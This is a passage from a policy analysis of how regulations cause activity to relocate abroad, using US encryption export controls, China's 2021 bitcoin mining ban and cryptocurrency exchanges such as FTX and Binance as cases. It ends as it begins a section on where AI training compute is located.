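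Many of the foreign products would probably have existed without American controls. Some governments and companies preferred domestic security products whatever American companies offered. New internet security standards prompted companies everywhere to write software. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998) expected expiring American patents to give foreign developers more opportunities. Canada had the third-largest number of products outside the United States, although Canadians could generally buy full-strength American encryption without an export licence. Canadian companies also sold abroad, so the controls may still have helped them, but they cannot have depended only on customers whom the controls had cut off.

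A comparison with American products might have helped explain the growth in foreign ones, since growth in both would point to rising demand. The survey had listed 963 American products in 1997. Hoffman and colleagues did not systematically update that number, but they expected it had risen too.

A count of foreign encryption products does not measure how widely they were used, because a program with ten customers counts the same as one with ten million. The National Research Council found that very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software such as word processors, and that people used stand-alone encryption programs less because they were less convenient. The advisory committee, which strongly criticised the controls, agreed that counting foreign products was not an accurate measure of the controls' effect.

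Foreign encryption products also varied in quality. When the National Research Council's committee read the manuals and brochures for some of them, it found serious flaws. A British program accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one came with a manufacturer-supplied "super-password". Intelligence agencies would lose little if their targets switched to products like these. However, the committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged the two groups comparable.

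A good foreign encryption product could do more damage than an American one because its maker did not have to show the US government how it worked, as American companies did to get an export licence. In this respect, the risk from foreign products relative to American ones could be above one, although flawed foreign products would lower the average.

Nobody could calculate a leakage rate from this evidence. The National Research Council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, let alone how many American exports the controls had prevented. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but companies replied that they did not apply when officials had told them informally to expect a refusal. The number of foreign sales that the controls had caused was just as uncertain.

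### The case for delay

The committee concluded that a main purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic. If a target adopted strong encryption in 2000 instead of 1996, the agencies would gain four years of readable messages, even if foreign products later replaced all the blocked exports.

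The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption by a "nontrivial" amount. American companies made more than half of world information technology sales, the controls had clearly limited their exports of strong encryption, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap in general-purpose software. These facts make a delay plausible, but the council did not estimate how long it lasted or how much intelligence it yielded. Major powers wrote their own encryption, so the controls did little to help the United States read their messages.

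Low use abroad is limited evidence that the export controls delayed encryption there, because few Americans used it either. The committee thought a lack of interest in security probably explained part of the low use in both places. But the controls had also weakened products sold in the United States, and the FBI told the committee that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption there. Comparing foreign with American use would therefore understate how much the controls delayed encryption abroad.

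The controls could also shorten the delay by encouraging foreign competitors. Their effect depended on customers preferring American software, and the longer that software lacked strong encryption, the more reason customers had to look elsewhere. Many European banks had already turned to Brokat. The National Research Council's committee therefore recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, and keeping some of them to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. Software was much harder to contain than encryption hardware, for which the committee thought the controls had worked reasonably well. Hardware has to be physically shipped, as do the AI chips whose export the United States now restricts.

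### The relaxation of 2000

The Clinton administration announced a major relaxation of the controls in September 1999 and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, companies reported their exports afterwards, and officials could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern.

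Relocation probably contributed to this decision as part of a broader argument about lost business. In 1998 the administration's own advisers had told it about foreign partnerships. RSA's warning was more credible than a threat to leave because the company had already opened its Brisbane office, and Bidzos cited the move while calling for further relaxation. But the industry mainly complained that foreign companies were winning customers, a problem that would have been just as serious if no American company had moved work abroad.

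Other pressures were also building. A machine costing about $250,000 broke a 56-bit DES key in 1998, so permission to export DES was no longer worth much. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes First Amendment challenges in the courts and a bill to promote secure online commerce that a Senate committee had approved. The Bureau of Export Administration's explanation was that the market for security products had grown and changed. This is consistent with the competition argument but doesn't show how much weight officials gave to that argument, let alone to relocation.

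RSA kept developing encryption software in Australia after the United States relaxed its export rules. Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market*, written after the technology crash of 2001, reports that the company still developed most of its encryption toolkits there, although most of the demand came from Europe and the United States. By then RSA had an experienced team in Brisbane, a city it had chosen partly for its reputation for security expertise.

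## Bitcoin miners after China's 2021 ban

China hosted more bitcoin mining than any other country until it banned mining in May and June 2021. Miners had to move their machines, unlike American encryption companies, which could leave their programmers at home and hire others abroad. The ban's effects are easier to measure than those of most restrictions because anyone can track the daily amount of mining worldwide.

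### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners keep its accounts by adding batches of payments, called blocks, to a public record. Their machines compete to add each block by guessing a number that solves a puzzle, and only the winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. In May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines were competing, according to de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*. Together they used about 13 gigawatts of electricity.

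The hash rate is the number of guesses miners make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a quintillion guesses a second, and the worldwide hash rate in May 2021 was about 160 EH/s. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. The difficulty is public, so anyone can use it and the speed at which new blocks appear to estimate the worldwide hash rate. Estimates for a single day are rough because finding a block depends on luck.

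### How researchers locate the machines

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, uses data from mining pools to estimate where the machines are, which the worldwide total does not show. Pools combine many miners' guesses and share the rewards, which gives each miner a steadier income. A pool can see the internet address of each mine that connects to it, and the address usually indicates a country. Three or four pools sent Cambridge their totals for each country. According to the centre's *Methodology*, the sample covered only 32–38% of the world's hash rate, and pools formerly headquartered in China dominated it.

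Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany each seemed to have more than 4% of the world's mining, although Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country. Miners normally avoid routing traffic through distant servers because delays can lose them rewards. A ban gives them a strong reason to accept that risk, so the map of mining locations is least reliable in the months after a ban, when it would be most useful.

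Two sudden shutdowns can be used to check Cambridge's map of Bitcoin mining. The map showed 44% of mining in China before the ban, and by early July the worldwide hash rate was 45% lower than in May. It showed 18% in Kazakhstan in August 2021, and the worldwide hash rate fell by 15% when the Kazakh government cut off the internet in January 2022. De Vries and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the map is a usable guide, though it may be wrong about particular countries.

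### The ban and the recovery

China's share of Bitcoin mining had been falling well before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the US share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Some of the later growth in those countries would therefore have happened without the ban.

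Inner Mongolia was the first Chinese province to ban mining, in March 2021. The national government announced its crackdown in May, and other provinces, including the mining centres of Sichuan and Xinjiang, had issued bans by the end of June. The worldwide hash rate reached a one-day low of 57 EH/s on 27 June, but that one-day figure probably exaggerates the fall, since a 45% drop from May's level would leave about 88 EH/s. In July and August, the mining pools reported practically no mining in China.

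Bitcoin's total hashrate then recovered quickly. Figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) imply monthly averages of about 121 EH/s in August 2021, 137 in September and 188 in January 2022. The daily total had almost returned to its pre-ban peak by 21 December, about six months after the low, and it set a new record of 248 EH/s in February.

| Share of worldwide hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
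|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

American mining grew by about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021, 8 EH/s a month from June to August, and nearly 6 EH/s a month from August to January. The acceleration is good evidence that the ban caused some of the growth, but the figures do not separate Chinese machines that arrived by ship from new ones that American companies bought.

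Russia has abundant energy and borders China, but its hash rate fell from 13.6 to 8.7 EH/s between August and January. The Cambridge researchers suggest that political risk deterred miners, since Russia's central bank was lobbying for a ban too.

### Covert mining in China

In September 2021 mining pools suddenly reported 30 EH/s of computing power in China, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had probably kept working in secret behind foreign proxy servers, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The secret miners used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines across small sites.

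If China had 44% of the world's mining and the worldwide total fell by 45%, almost every Chinese machine must have been off in early July. Covert mining could have continued throughout at September's scale only if China's original share was well above 44%. Many Chinese miners probably switched off for a few weeks and restarted during the summer, rather than mining covertly throughout, in which case some of the apparent recovery abroad was in China.

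Covert mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of world hashrate at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. Philpot (2026), in the third-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts it at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, still third behind the United States and Russia. These estimates come from Luxor, which runs a mining pool and trades mining machines, and are not directly comparable with Cambridge's.

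China's hash rate is now higher than the roughly 70 EH/s it had before the ban. Chinese miners are not necessarily using more electricity than before, because newer machines compute far more hashes with the same power.

*Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (Miner Weekly, 2025) cites industry sources who said dealers were sending large batches of machines to sparsely populated Xinjiang. Anonymous posts claimed that police there had seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but the newsletter could not confirm this. Philpot also attributes the recent decline in China's hash rate to enforcement in Xinjiang, but the evidence for this is weak. China's hash rate fell by 4% in the latest quarter, less than the 6.3% fall worldwide, which came as a low bitcoin price made older machines unprofitable.

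### Leakage after one month and one year

To estimate the leakage rate, the table combines the worldwide totals with Cambridge's shares.

| Hash rate (EH/s) | World | China | Other countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2021 | 160 | 70 | 90 |
| Early July 2021 | 88 | 0 reported | 88 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 reported | 121 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

About a month after the ban, the leakage rate was somewhere between roughly zero and about 14%. The lower figure is based on a loss of 70 EH/s in China and no gain in other countries. The higher figure is based on Rauchs, who reports a smaller worldwide fall of 38% in June. That would leave 99 EH/s in total and a gain of 9 or 10 EH/s abroad.

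The August figures are much less certain. If China had no mining that month, the rise of 31 EH/s abroad gives a leakage rate of 44%. But if the 30 EH/s that appeared in China in September was already running there in August behind foreign proxies, there was hardly any leakage.

Cambridge's country figures from this period end in January 2022, about eight months after the crackdown began, so no one can directly calculate the relocation rate for a full year. By then, mining had risen by 58 EH/s in other countries and fallen by about 31 EH/s in China. Dividing the increase by the decrease gives almost 190%, but this includes growth that would have happened without the ban.

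Removing that growth requires an estimate of what the worldwide total would have been without the ban. The total rose from about 149 EH/s in January 2021 to 160 in May. At the same pace, it would have reached about 182 EH/s by January 2022, slightly less than the actual 188. On this estimate, other countries had replaced all the mining that China lost, so leakage was about 100%. The same trend reaches only 192 EH/s by May 2022, and daily readings had already passed that level in December 2021, so about 100% is also the best estimate after one year.

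Four months is a short period from which to project a trend. If instead the worldwide total in January was still 10% lower because of the ban, it would have been 208 EH/s without it. If China had kept its 44% share, it would have had 92 EH/s and other countries 117. The ban would then have cut Chinese mining by 52 EH/s and raised mining abroad by 31, a leakage rate of 60%. If China's share would have fallen to 35% by then without the ban, the rate is only 37%.

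However, there is good reason to expect nearly complete leakage in the long run. Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins however many machines compete for them. A foreign miner with 1% of the world's hash rate in May would have had 1.8% after the total fell by 45%, and earned 1.8 times as many coins once the difficulty had adjusted. This makes it profitable to add machines until the total recovers. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) therefore argues that a national ban should not permanently lower the worldwide hash rate unless it permanently lowers bitcoin's price.

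The one-month figure is much lower because machines take time to move. Chinese owners could unplug theirs in a day, but then had to ship them and find a building with enough power. Foreign miners had an immediate reason to expand, but manufacturers could not supply new machines that quickly. A study that ended in July 2021 would have found that the ban had cut worldwide mining by nearly half.

Bitcoin's fixed reward also makes it an extreme case. When a country stops making an ordinary product, the price usually rises and customers buy less, so foreign producers do not replace all of the lost output. Bitcoin's total reward does not shrink when miners shut down, so the remaining miners receive everything the others used to earn.

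### Carbon emissions

The ban may have made mining dirtier. De Vries and colleagues combined Cambridge's map with data on how each country generates electricity. They estimated that mining produced an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, an increase of 17%, while the renewable share of its electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%.

China's 2021 ban cut miners off from hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, where many had spent the rainy season. Some moved to Kazakhstan, which burns hard coal in inefficient power stations. In the United States, the growth of mining brought disused fossil-fuel plants in New York state back into service.

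With mining emitting 17% more carbon per unit of electricity, the ban would reduce worldwide emissions only while mining used at least 14% less electricity than it would have without the ban. Mining probably did use that much less in July 2021. If all the displaced mining later resumed elsewhere (a leakage rate of 100%), the ban then raised emissions.

The 17% figure is uncertain. It relies on 2019 power generation data and on a map that omits covert mining in China. It also uses each grid's average emissions, although a new mine may cause a coal or gas plant to run more. Removing the doubtful German and Irish mines raises the August estimate by another 3%.

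Any increase may also have been temporary. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Turn to Renewables as Industry Matures* (2025) reports that more than half of the mining in Cambridge's 2025 survey used sustainable energy. The survey covered companies with about half of the world's hash rate, and these may be cleaner than companies that did not respond.

The Chinese government could still achieve some of its aims at home. In *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) reports that the government officially wanted to burn less coal, and suggests that it also wanted more control over electronic payments. Mining in Texas does not interfere with either aim.

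### Power shortages in Kazakhstan

Estecahandy spent three months in Kazakhstan in 2023 interviewing people in the industry. The sales manager of one large mining company told him that after the Chinese announcement he received dozens of calls a day from owners looking for somewhere to put their machines. Trucks full of machines crossed the border from China.

Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1–2% a year. In the first ten months, demand was 1,500 megawatts higher than a year earlier. Mining could account for much of this increase. Kazakhstan's hash rate rose by about 14 EH/s between April and October, which would have needed more than 1,100 megawatts if the country's mining machines were as efficient as the worldwide average in May.

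On 25 January 2022, southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for about 12 hours. The region's grid was already weak. Many of its power stations and transmission lines were old, and the lines could not carry enough electricity from northern Kazakhstan, which had a surplus, to the south. Rapid growth in mining after China's ban weakened the grid further and contributed to the outage.

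Kazakhstan then imposed its own restrictions. By mid-March the authorities had announced the closure of 106 mines, 51 of them by force. One owner told Estecahandy that she had declared her small mines and paid the required tax in 2021, but police shut her down and said they had found her through the declaration. Undeclared mines that she knew of kept running.

By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan had fallen out of the ten largest mining countries, with a hashrate of about 15 EH/s. A country that receives relocated work may therefore not keep it for long, especially if it causes problems there.

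### Why the machines could move

Several features of mining made it unusually easy to relocate:

- Mines consist of many small machines. Owners could load them onto trucks and did not have to move them all at once. Many had practice, because they already moved machines between Xinjiang and Sichuan with the seasons.
- The machines had a resale market. An owner who did not want to operate abroad could sell to someone who did. One dealer in the Kazakh capital told Estecahandy that he had obtained "a huge amount" of machines, which quickly found buyers.
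- Few people had to move. Owners could rent space and a power connection from a foreign company that already had a site and staff.
- Miners need an internet connection but no customers nearby, so they can go wherever electricity is cheapest.
- Other countries had spare power, and a basic site is cheap to build. Frances (2026), in *Mining Faces AI Competition*, cites costs of $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, roughly a tenth of the figure for AI data centres. Mines can also tolerate interruptions, so they can use power that many other customers can't.
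- China banned mining but let the machines leave. A ban on exporting them would have left owners with a choice between scrapping them and mining covertly.

Moving was still harder for some miners than for others. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared Bitcoin with Ethereum, another digital currency, whose miners then used general-purpose graphics chips. After the ban, Bitcoin mining became concentrated among fewer participants relative to Ethereum, and took more than six months to spread out again as widely as before.

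Ju and colleagues attribute this to bitcoin machines being useless for anything else. An Ethereum miner could sell graphics chips outside the industry or use them for other work. A bitcoin miner had to transport the machines and go without income until they were running again, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. Specialised equipment therefore slows a move, but it also gives the owner a stronger reason to leave, because the machines have no legal use left at home.

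## Cryptocurrency exchanges and token companies that changed jurisdiction

A cryptocurrency exchange, a business that lets people buy, sell and store digital coins online, can change jurisdiction with much less effort than Bitcoin miners, who had to ship their machines out of China. The exchange registers a company in another country, gets whatever licence that country requires and moves a few managers. Its software can stay on the same rented servers, and many of its staff can work from anywhere. Token companies, which raise money by selling newly created coins to the public, often have even less to move.

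Customers are less mobile than these companies. Dufouleur (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* that people can usually trade only in their own country's currency, partly because they need a local bank account, so prices differ between countries. VoxEU reports that bitcoin has at times cost over 50% more in South Korea than in the United States. That gap would probably not last if Koreans could buy freely on American exchanges.

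### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015 New York State introduced the BitLicense, a licence for digital-currency businesses with requirements on capital, cyber security and preventing money laundering. According to Baker McKenzie (2018), it covered business done in New York or with New York residents, which made it a place-based and a sale-based rule. A company in Manhattan needed a licence even if all its customers lived in Ohio, and a company in San Francisco needed one to serve customers in Manhattan.

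ShapeShift, which let people swap one digital currency for another, stopped serving customers in New York within about a week (Roberts, 2015, *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*). By August, according to Reason, 22 companies had applied for a licence and ten had announced they would stop serving New Yorkers instead.

Few of the best-known companies that left New York had much there to move, although WAMC (2015) called their departure an "exodus". Kraken was based in San Francisco, LocalBitcoins in Finland and Bitfinex in Hong Kong. Fortune (2015) reported that leaving meant "literal moving trucks" for companies with headquarters in the state, while others only had to close New Yorkers' accounts. Bitfinex had 39% of the world's bitcoin trading at the time, according to an index cited by SiliconANGLE (2015), and could keep nearly all of it without New York.

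The cost of applying mattered most to small companies. LocalBitcoins said the licence was too expensive and time-consuming for all but large firms. Coinbase, already one of the biggest American exchanges, stayed. Nearly three years later, only four companies had obtained a licence, according to Wieczner (2018), and ShapeShift's chief executive called the scheme "an absolute failure".

The rule may not have been the only problem. A Reuters report in Fortune, *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016), blames the departure of the regulator's chief, which left applications undecided. The delays may explain why so few companies replaced those that withdrew in the summer of 2015, but they can't explain the withdrawals, which came before companies could know how slow the process would be. The Nilson Report (2026) counts more than two dozen licences since 2015, so the state eventually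 attracted companies without abandoning the requirement.

### FTX's move to the Bahamas

FTX, then the second most popular cryptocurrency exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. Digital Money Box's *FTX Relocates From Hong Kong to Bitcoin-Friendly Bahamas* (2021) reports that FTX remained incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda and had just obtained licences for subsidiaries in the Bahamas and Gibraltar. The company was moving only "some key operations", according to The Block's *FTX will begin to move key operations to Bahamas* (2021).

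The following April, the prime minister attended the groundbreaking for a $60 million headquarters and said that FTX's arrival would help create about 400 local jobs. Fortune (2022) later learned from local builders that construction had never begun, so FTX had operated under its new regulator for more than a year without the planned headquarters.

Blockworks' *Bankman-Fried Says FTX No Longer Calls Hong Kong ‘Home’. Here’s Why* reports that FTX gave two reasons for the move, friendlier regulation and no compulsory quarantine for travellers. Hong Kong's pandemic rules were among the strictest in the world, so some international companies had reason to leave regardless of its financial regulation. But regulation probably did influence FTX's choice of the Bahamas, which had a law written for digital assets. Another Fortune (2022) article reports that the Bahamas would have allowed highly leveraged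 derivatives (bets made largely with borrowed money) that the United States did not.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. It had let Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder Sam Bankman-Fried also controlled, spend customers' deposits. Evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial showed that Alameda had had special access to FTX's accounts since 2019, when the exchange was in Hong Kong, so the fraud did not start with the move to the Bahamas. Regulators in both places failed to stop it in time.

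FTX's American affiliate had no BitLicense, New York's cryptocurrency licence, and did not accept New York residents as customers. The licensing rule, which companies had called a failure in 2018, therefore kept most New Yorkers' savings out of FTX, but it did not protect customers elsewhere.

### Binance's missing headquarters

Binance, the largest exchange, went further than FTX and for years declined to say where it was based. It started in China in 2017 and moved to Japan when China banned exchanges that year. After a warning from the Japanese regulator, it announced a move to Malta, but in 2020 Malta's regulator said it had never authorised the company. By then Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was saying that it had no headquarters in the usual sense.

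No single regulator was therefore responsible for the whole company. American law still applied because it depended on whom Binance served. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, the exchange had more customers in the United States than in any other country. This required it to register there and run checks against money laundering, but it did neither properly.

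In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans from its main exchange and opened a separate one for them, Binance.US. Privately, its executives planned to keep the biggest American traders on the main exchange by helping them open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Employees also phoned these customers and encouraged them to submit information suggesting that they were outside the United States.

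Between August 2017 and October 2022, Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from American users. It also arranged more than $898 million in trades between Americans and people in Iran, in breach of US sanctions. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Zhao pleaded guilty in Seattle the same day and stepped down (Schwartz, 2023). He had been living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and flew in voluntarily. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

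### Prosecution after the harm

FTX and Binance can both support the claim that changing a company's legal seat does little to shield it from American law. American prosecutors charged FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in New York, had him extradited from the Bahamas within weeks of the exchange's collapse, and won a conviction in November 2023. Many FTX customers had sent their dollars to accounts at an American bank. After Binance's plea, the deputy attorney general said that companies serving U.S. customers "must obey U.S. law."

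Binance admitted the facts in its guilty plea, so the plea is good evidence of what the company did. It is weaker evidence that American law reaches every company abroad, because prosecutors publicize the cases they win. They would have had much less basis for a case against a firm that never dealt with Americans or dollars.

An exchange can avoid naming a headquarters, but it still needs a bank that will accept its customers' money. Research on bitcoin prices supports the view that this dependence gives governments much of their power over exchanges. Dufouleur compared prices in 22 countries with the dates when rules took effect. Where governments barred banks from dealing in cryptocurrency, local prices moved further from the dollar price, which suggests that the rule cut the local market off from the rest of the world. Where rules made the market more transparent, local prices moved closer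 to the dollar price. *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (2020) likewise concludes that cryptocurrency markets rely on regulated financial institutions to operate.

However, both prosecutions came after the harm. Binance broke the law for about five years before its guilty plea, and according to the Justice Department, its crimes helped it become the world's largest exchange. The $4.3 billion penalty was about 2.7 times its profit from American users, but that profit excludes whatever the company gained elsewhere from its size. FTX's customers had already lost access to their money when prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried. A bankruptcy court later approved a plan to repay most of them what their accounts had been worth in dollars in November 2022, plus interest. By then, Bitcoin's price had nearly quadrupled, so many customers who had held it were still much worse off than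 if they had kept their coins.

Companies that changed their legal seat therefore avoided supervision but not always punishment. Late enforcement helps with financial losses because a court can recover money and return it. It would help much less with irreversible harm, unless the prospect of prison deterred people beforehand. That prospect evidently did not deter Zhao, who told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

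### Singapore's order to leave or get a licence

A host country can also decide that it no longer wants certain companies based there. In June 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore told local digital-token companies with only foreign customers to get a licence by the end of the month or stop serving them. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers* reports that the regulator would "generally" not issue one. The regulator considered such businesses a higher money-laundering risk and said it could not supervise them effectively if they operated mainly abroad.

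The order did not affect companies already licensed to serve people in Singapore, which could also keep serving foreigners, according to the regulator's statement in Caproasia. It targeted companies that had little more than an address in Singapore and whose customers were all abroad. Singapore had the least to lose if these companies left, but its reputation could suffer if one of them turned out to be another FTX.

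*Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised* (Goh, 2025) describes companies scrambling to move operations and staff before the deadline. The regulator replied that they should have expected the rule. CMS's *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers* (2025) notes that parliament had passed the underlying law in 2022. Many companies apparently waited until the last month, which suggests that they hoped for a licence or thought they could leave quickly. These reports do not say how many left or where they went.

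If such a company reopened in Dubai, its customers in Brazil or Nigeria might not notice. Nearly all the activity that Singapore lost could therefore continue abroad. The order would reduce that activity worldwide only if other countries also turned these companies away or the cost of moving made some close.

### Trading and token sales after new rules

Trading volume is a better measure of activity than registrations. *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) summarises the most direct test, by Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania. They collected dozens of major regulatory actions in China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and looked for unusual changes in bitcoin and ether trading around each one. If traders were fleeing, volume should have fallen on exchanges in the country that acted. Feinstein and Werbach found essentially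 no evidence that it did, and concluded that capital flight should not be a main concern for regulators.

This conclusion is too strong. The margins of error for 23 American actions mostly extend far on both sides of zero, so the data are also compatible with large losses or gains. The study also covers only the two biggest currencies. Feinstein and Werbach (2020) acknowledge in *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* that exchanges serving Americans sometimes avoid listing other tokens, and trading in those could move abroad without affecting bitcoin volumes. Volume by country is also hard to interpret when the largest exchange won't say which country it is in.

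Harsher measures had clearer effects. Borri and Shaknov (2020), in *Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets*, found an unprecedented drop in Chinese trading after the government severely restricted it. Trading in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars rose sharply, as did trading on Chinese peer-to-peer sites, where people deal directly with one another. Some trading therefore moved abroad and some continued in China. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations*, which covers six markets with 99% of world trading, also finds that regulation discourages local trading for some time. Feinstein and Werbach's result may hold for ordinary rules, which let trading continue, but it offers little evidence about severe restrictions.

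In September 2017 China and South Korea prohibited initial coin offerings, in which a new company sells tokens to raise money. Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, in *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, studied offerings in up to 108 other countries. They estimate that the number of offerings there rose by 83% soon after the bans and then fell by 21% a quarter. The number of low-rated offerings rose by 133%, but the amount of money raised did not immediately increase.

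Bellavitis and colleagues think the surge came from entrepreneurs elsewhere hurrying to sell tokens before their own governments followed with bans, rather than from Chinese and Korean founders moving abroad. If so, the bans increased token sales abroad without firms relocating or foreign companies winning the lost business. The evidence that the bans caused the surge is weak. They happened at the same time for every country in the study, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Bitcoin's price also soared in late 2017 and crashed in 2018, which would have produced much the same rise and fall in token sales. The study controls for the price, but it is difficult to remove the effect of a mania that way.

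### Where the developers live

American companies most often cited the US share of cryptocurrency programmers as proof of relocation. Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, published annual counts of people who contribute to public cryptocurrency code. The firm's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) puts the US share at 19%, about half its 2015 level, and warns that the country may keep losing its edge "without clear crypto policy", from which the firm would benefit.

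The American share of cryptocurrency developers fell because other countries gained developers faster, which does not show that Americans left. Electric Capital also reports that the number of developers has grown by 39% a year since 2015. At that rate, the worldwide total grew about nineteenfold in nine years, so the United States would have almost ten times as many developers as before even with half the share.

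The American share of contributors also fell in open-source software that no one was restricting. Wachs, Schueller and colleagues (2021), in *The Geography of Open Source Software*, located more than half a million active contributors to GitHub, the main code-sharing website. Americans made up 24.6% of them in 2021, compared with 38.7% in a 2010 study. Rossi (2022), in *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, also finds that contributors to public code have become steadily more spread out around the world.

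If the US share of cryptocurrency developers had declined at the same proportional rate as the US share on GitHub, it would have fallen from 38% in 2015 to about 26% in 2024. It actually fell to 19%. This difference-in-differences estimate suggests that about 12 of the 19 percentage points would have been lost anyway, and that American policy could explain at most the other seven or so. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different years and use different methods.

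Electric Capital's own editions also disagree:

- Blockworks' *US Losing Ground on Blockchain Developer Share* reports a US share of 29% and an Asian share of 13% from the edition covering 2022.
- Electric Capital's *The US Continues to Lose Its Share of Crypto Developers* gives a US share of 40% in 2018 and 26% at the end of 2023.
- The October 2024 edition gives 19% for the United States and 32% for Asia.

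Asia's share is unlikely to have more than doubled in two years, so much of the change between editions probably reflects new data or methods. The 2024 edition relies on locations that about 110,000 of 366,000 developers chose to report. If Indian programmers became more willing than Americans to state their location, the US share would fall even if nobody moved.

The counts also leave out private code (Fortune, 2024), and exchanges keep much of their code private. A programmer in Texas can work for a company registered in the Cayman Islands, so even a perfect count of developers would not show where the companies were.

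### Coinbase and the companies that came back

In April 2023 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in London that the company would consider relocating if American rules did not become clearer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, had warned Coinbase that it might sue, and sued in June. Coinbase opened a derivatives exchange for non-American customers under a licence from Bermuda, but it kept its American exchange, which earned most of its revenue, and fought the SEC in court. When New York introduced the BitLicense, Coinbase had similarly stayed in the state and obtained the licence. In late 2025 Coinbase decided to move its legal seat from Delaware to Texas.

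Coinbase's Bermuda exchange is still a small case of leakage, because the company might have built it at home under different rules. But the leakage was far less than Armstrong's remark would suggest if taken as a forecast.

In 2025 the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance, and Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value. As policy changed, several companies entered the American market or returned to it. Nexo, a lender that had announced its withdrawal in 2022 after disputes with regulators, said in April 2025 that it would come back. The same month, the exchange OKX opened to Americans, with a regional headquarters in California.

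Nexo's return is better evidence than OKX's American opening that rules had kept a company out, because Nexo blamed regulators when it left. OKX had already served American customers. Two months before the opening, it pleaded guilty to doing so without the required registration and agreed to pay more than $500 million. The opening brought its existing business under American supervision.

Galaxy Digital, a financial company, moved its legal seat from the Cayman Islands to Delaware in May 2025. It had announced the plan in 2021, under the previous administration, and its main office was already in New York. A count of companies returning to the United States would include Galaxy, although its staff were already there.

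High prices also made the American market more attractive in 2025, when bitcoin traded above $100,000 for much of the year, and would have drawn some companies in even under the old rules. New York provides a partial check on the effect of the rule changes because it kept its BitLicense requirement. Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) reports that MoonPay, Bullish, Strike and Galaxy obtained BitLicenses between June 2025 and May 2026, and that the bar "remains high". Four licences in a year is a fast pace for a scheme that issued about four in its first three years. Higher prices and friendlier federal policy probably made the licence worth the trouble, though New York may also have started processing applications faster.

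## Where AI training compute sits and how fast it could move

Unlike a cryptocurrency exchange, a frontier AI developer needs large amounts of compute to operate. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, in data centers that can take nearly two years to build and draw as much power as a city. Those data centers will stay where they are, but the world's stock of AI compute more than doubles every year, so within a year or two most of it will be at sites companies are choosing now.

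### National shares of AI compute

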